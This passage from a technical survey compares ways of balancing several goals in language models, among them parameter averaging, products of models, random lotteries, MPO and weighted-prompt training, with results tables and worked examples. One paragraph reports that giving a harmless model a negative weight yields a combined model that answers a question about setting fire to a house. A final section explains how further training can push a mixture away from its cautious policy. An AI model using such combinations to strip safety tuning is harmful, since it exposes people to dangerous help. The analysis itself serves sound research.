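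If the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters averages their *logits*, the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities. This is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the guarantee for the product also holds for parameter averaging in this case. Averaging can fail for attention layers, which multiply two matrices together. Flipping the signs of both matrices leaves the model's behavior unchanged, but averaging the flipped model with the original reduces both matrices to zero.

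### Products, averages and a calculated lottery

Shi and colleagues tuned copies of Llama 2 7B separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. With equal weights on all three, multi-objective decoding earned 12.8% more overall reward than averaging the copies' parameters, and it did better on each pair of goals.

The product generally did better than training on weighted rewards at balancing the quality and faithfulness of summaries, but worse at balancing harmlessness and humor. In theory the two methods have the same optimum, so these differences come from imperfect training and from the way the product chooses tokens. Shi and colleagues also caution that higher reward alone doesn't show which method is better. They couldn't measure how far their method moved from the reference model, so they could only inspect sample answers.

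Wang and colleagues use the product to protect the goal with the lowest score. They first shift each reward so that its own single-goal model has a penalized score of zero. Any other policy's penalized score on that goal is minus β times its KL divergence from the goal's own model. The policy with the best worst-case score is therefore the one whose largest divergence from any single-goal model is smallest. In the example with the shared third answer, the product's divergence from each model is 0.59, compared with 0.82 for the lottery. MPO estimates the right weights from sampled answers, without more reinforcement learning.

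One experiment tested MPO on Qwen 2.5 7B with three goals: helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. It compared MPO with parameter averaging and with max-min training, which uses reinforcement learning to raise the lowest reward directly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the reference model's.

None of these studies tests a true lottery over separately tuned models, but a lottery's expected score is the average of the single-goal models' published scores. The last row of the table gives this average for even odds. The result is approximate because the win rates leave out ties.

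| Method | Lowest of the three win rates, β = 0.1 | Lowest of the three win rates, β = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Averaged parameters | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| Max-min training | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Even lottery, calculated | 47.3% | 47.9% |

At the weaker penalty, the lottery would have had the highest minimum by a small margin, although every method in the table was less helpful than the reference model. At the stronger penalty, MPO was clearly ahead and was the only method with a win rate above 50% on all three goals.

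The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplication, because Wang and colleagues trained the single-goal models with DPO and the max-min model with PPO. They also didn't compare MPO with a model trained on an explicit weighted sum of rewards, though their theorem covers that case. In the closest test, a smaller one on movie reviews, a model tuned on pooled preferences for positive sentiment and brevity failed to write positive reviews, while MPO balanced the two goals.

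A second test by Shi and colleagues, which allows a broader comparison, combined a coding model with 7 billion parameters and safety and general models with 13 billion each. Their parameters can't be averaged because the models differ in size. Each cell below gives the product's score, followed by the calculated score of a lottery with the same weights.

| Weights: coding / safety / general | General reasoning | Mathematics | Toxicity (lower is better) | Coding |
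|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 55.7 / 48.9 | 48.5 / 42.7 | 0.01 / 2.0 | 22.0 / 31.7 |
| 0.57 / 0.10 / 0.33 | 55.0 / 49.1 | 49.0 / 39.7 | 0.63 / 3.2 | 35.4 / 35.4 |
| 0.75 / 0.10 / 0.15 | 53.0 / 49.1 | 44.0 / 36.7 | 0.58 / 3.9 | 45.1 / 38.0 |

The product is better on nearly every measure. With equal weights, however, its coding score falls below 26.2, the score of the worst original model. A lottery's expected score can't fall below that of its worst component. The identity doesn't explain the product's gains here, because the coding model was trained with ordinary supervised learning, not on a KL-penalized reward.

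Products also allow negative weights, which have no equivalent in a lottery. Shi and colleagues gave a helpful model a weight of 5 and a harmless one a weight of −4. The harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the combined model answered a question about setting fire to a house. A developer who lets users choose the weights should therefore restrict which weights are allowed, though anyone who can run both models can still build the harmful combination.

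The weights given to each goal can change while a model generates an answer. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that recalculates them for each block of text to favor the goal that is doing worst. In tests with up to ten goals, this method consistently gave better worst-case rewards than equal weights, though both did worse as the number of goals grew. The method took less than 4.5% longer than comparable decoding methods.

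In experiments from *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026), averaging the parameters of two single-goal models seems to work less well than choosing between the models by an even lottery. On Llama 3.1 8B, an AI judge gave the averaged model 4.03 for helpfulness and 8.33 for harmlessness. The lottery's expected scores, which are the averages of the two single-goal models' scores, are 4.68 and 8.59. The paper's own method, which trains one model on both goals, beat both alternatives with scores of 5.71 and 9.28.

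There are more elaborate ways to merge parameters. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve of them with three methods that mix training data for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The paper's own merging method, which reduces noise in the parameter changes and keeps a different amount of detail in each layer, scored 2% to 5% better than data mixing and 1% to 3% better than earlier merging methods. These results modestly favor merging, but the proportions of data in a training set are only a rough substitute for weights on rewards.

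### One model for every weighting

A single training run can now cover many ways of weighting several rewards. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weights in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train one model to maximize the reward with those weights. They use an adversarial procedure to concentrate training on the weightings where the model does worst.

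On a test of harmlessness and helpfulness with Llama 2 7B, training the single model took 8.95 GPU hours. Averaging two single-goal models took 18.53 hours, and training separately for eleven weightings took 101.94. The single model matched or beat both alternatives, and it kept its lead when Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with reward models that they hadn't used in training. They didn't compare it with multi-objective decoding, so it is unclear which of those two methods performs better.

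In one of their examples, the weighted model gives an answer that a lottery can't. When asked which animals someone could hunt for fun, the model lists them if all the weight is on helpfulness and refuses if all the weight is on harmlessness. With equal weights, it lists the animals and tells the user to check local laws and get a license. A lottery over the two extremes would refuse half the time and list the animals without that advice the other half.

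### Does linear scalarization fail for language models?

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that linear scalarization with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". They argue that this failure is especially serious for language models because the mapping from a network's parameters to its scores is non-convex.

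The theorem is correct, but a non-convex mapping from parameters to scores doesn't make the front non-convex. The front's shape depends on the set of achievable scores, however the parameters map to them. Suppose a model has one parameter θ and gives answer A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and answer B otherwise. If A scores (10, 0) and B scores (0, 10), the model's expected scores are nonlinear in θ, but they all lie on the straight line between those two points.

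If a language model can assign any probabilities to its answers, the set of average scores it can achieve on the objectives is convex, and varying the objectives' weights can reach the whole Pareto front. *SURF* finds the same under standard conditions when each objective includes a KL penalty, because the problem is then strongly convex in how often the policy takes each action.

The claim of failure therefore holds only if the class of policies is restricted, for example because the system must give a single fixed answer to each prompt or because the network cannot represent some distributions. The front must also bend inward. Hu and colleagues proved that this can happen in narrow linear networks, but none of the studies discussed here demonstrates it for a real language model.

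A toy problem in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily the explanations can be confused. They report that training on weighted preferences misses much of the Pareto front, while maximizing one reward with a limit on the other comes close to it. The input $x$ and the answer $y$ are numbers between 0 and 1, and the rewards have two versions.

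In one version, the rewards are $(x+y)^2$ and $\log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$. For any input, every weighted sum is highest at $y=0$ or $y=1$, so no choice of weights makes a system that has to give one answer choose an intermediate value. The geometry is the same as in Deep Sea Treasure, and a lottery over the two extreme answers again does better than the intermediate ones. With $x=0$, the answer $y=0.5$ scores 0.25 and −0.41, while an even lottery has expected scores of 0.50 and −0.35.

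In the other version, the rewards are $e^x+\sqrt{y}-y$ and $-\sin x-y^2$. Both are concave in $y$, so for a given input every trade-off on the front maximizes some weighted sum of the two rewards. If training misses some of these trade-offs, the shape of the front is not the cause.

### When training misses a reachable trade-off

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems to be accurate, brief and clear, with three fixed weightings and three learning algorithms. Their first method multiplies the weighted reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model extends the set of best trade-offs found so far. It beat fixed weights on all three goals in four of the nine comparisons and gave mixed results in the other five. In the best case, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850, average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens, and clarity rose from 0.962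 to 0.970. The experiments don't show that any trade-off is unreachable.

This method multiplies every goal by the same factor, so it never changes their relative weights. Its gains must come from how strongly the model learns at each step. A second method shifts weight toward goals with more room to improve, and its Pareto fronts beat those from all three fixed weightings tested, though another fixed weighting might do as well. Lu and colleagues also observe that the easier goals stop improving early while still receiving equal weight, which is a simpler explanation for the gains.

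*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) gives better evidence that the problem is in the training. Lu and Jiang tested nine ways of combining goals, including fixed weights, Lagrange multipliers and a smoothed Chebyshev rule. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, nearly all of them made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, a pattern they call *cross-objective interference*. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same training procedure, only fixed weights caused it. The Chebyshev rule can reach points on an inward-bending front that weighted sums can't, so it should have prevented the interference on both models if the shape of the front were the only cause.

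Lu and Jiang explain the first effects of training with a covariance. For a small KL-penalized update of size η, the change in goal $m$ is approximately

$$\Delta V_m \approx \eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(r_m, s),$$

where $s$ is the combined score and the covariance is taken over the model's current answers. A goal improves if answers that score well on it also tend to have high combined scores.

Training on a combined score can make one goal worse at first even when nothing conflicts at the optimum. Suppose a model gives a correct but long and unclear answer 49.5% of the time, a wrong but short and clear one 49.5% of the time, and one that is correct, short and clear 1% of the time. With equal weights, the answers' combined scores are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The covariance between accuracy and the combined score is −0.08, so ideal small updates initially lower accuracy, from 51% to about 22%. Accuracy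 rises again once the best answer becomes common enough, and then approaches 100%. Anyone who stopped training partway through would see a severe trade-off, even though one answer is best on every goal and the weights were right from the start.

Lu and Jiang's remedy raises a goal's weight when the corresponding covariance falls below a target. On a set of mathematics problems, it raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435. Accuracy still fell by 0.101 from its peak, compared with 0.149 under fixed weights. Lu and Jiang also show that training can stall when the model gives very little probability to the best answer, which may explain why the results depend so much on the starting model.

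Other recent work also points to optimization as the problem. Tan and colleagues argue that weighted training gets stuck where the goals' gradients cancel out, even though it could reach a better policy by accepting a temporary loss on one goal. Their method reduces the penalty for such a loss when the other goals gain enough. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object that training on a weighted loss may find no update that improves every goal. But no such update exists at any Pareto-optimal point, so its absence alone doesn't show that anything has gone wrong.

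Chen and colleagues adjust each update to reduce the conflict between gradients, and limit the adjustment to keep it consistent with the chosen weights. They report better trade-offs on summarization and safety tasks, but they also prove that the method converges to critical points of the same weighted loss. Its advantage must therefore come from how quickly or how well it reaches the solutions that fixed weights already define.

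### Evenly spaced weights, unevenly spaced models

A front can also appear to have gaps because the developer tried too few weights where the policy changes quickly. In the three-answer example with scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), raising the first goal's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 raises its expected reward from 0.48 to 0.83, while raising the weight from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.003. Of eleven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1, only three give an expected reward between 0.05 and 0.95. A plot would show two clusters and a sparse middle, although every point in between is reachable.

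*SURF* corrects the spacing by choosing the weights differently, without changing the underlying training method. It trains models at a few weights and measures the distances between neighboring models' scores. It uses these distances to estimate how much of the front each range of weights covers, then picks new weights that divide the front into equal lengths. It updates the estimate after each round of training. In tests on simple choice problems, simulated control tasks and language models, *SURF* covered the front more evenly than the methods it was compared with.

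Developers can change the weights in a product of models without retraining, so trying more closely spaced weights takes little extra work. With a lottery that picks one model at random, they don't need to try closely spaced weights to find the expected scores, because those scores change linearly with the probability of picking each model.

### Training a mixture further

A developer might prefer to build the random choice of policy into one network, so that it follows one policy on some runs and another on the rest. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows that further reinforcement learning can destroy such a mixture.

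Suppose a model follows policy $i$ with probability $w_i$, and that policy earns an expected reward of $r_i$ on the training tasks. The expected reward, $\sum_i w_i r_i$, is highest when all the probability is on the best policy, unless there is a tie. If training adjusts the logits that set these probabilities, each logit changes at the rate

$$w_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the current average reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with less than the maximum reward eventually disappears. If several policies tie for best while others do worse, any initial lead among the best ones keeps growing.

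They tested this by training Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters. Both characters saw the same multiple-choice questions, each labeled A or B. "Alice" answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. After supervised training on equal numbers of examples, the model answered as each character about half the time.

Barzdukas and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on questions labeled A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labeled A and fell from 0.40 to zero on those labeled B, although the questions were identical. Training on the other label had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

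The mixture also behaved much as a lottery would. In preliminary runs that sampled answers according to the model's own probabilities, accuracy on questions labeled A doubled from 0.30 to 0.60 as Alice's share rose from about half to nearly all. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing a lottery over policies. However, the two policies were artificial, and the study examined how training generalizes rather than how to balance goals.

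If a model mixes a cautious policy with a more permissive one, later training that rewards only task completion will favor the permissive policy whenever caution lowers reward, even if no training example is about safety. A KL penalty toward the original mixture slows the change but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the two policies start at even odds, never give the same answer, and one always earns 0.1 more reward than the other. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the optimum under the penalty draws 73% of answers from the higher-reward policy. Keeping the policies in two separate models and choosing between them at random, outside either model, avoids this drift because training either model leaves the odds unchanged. However, the developer has to store both models and retrain each separately.
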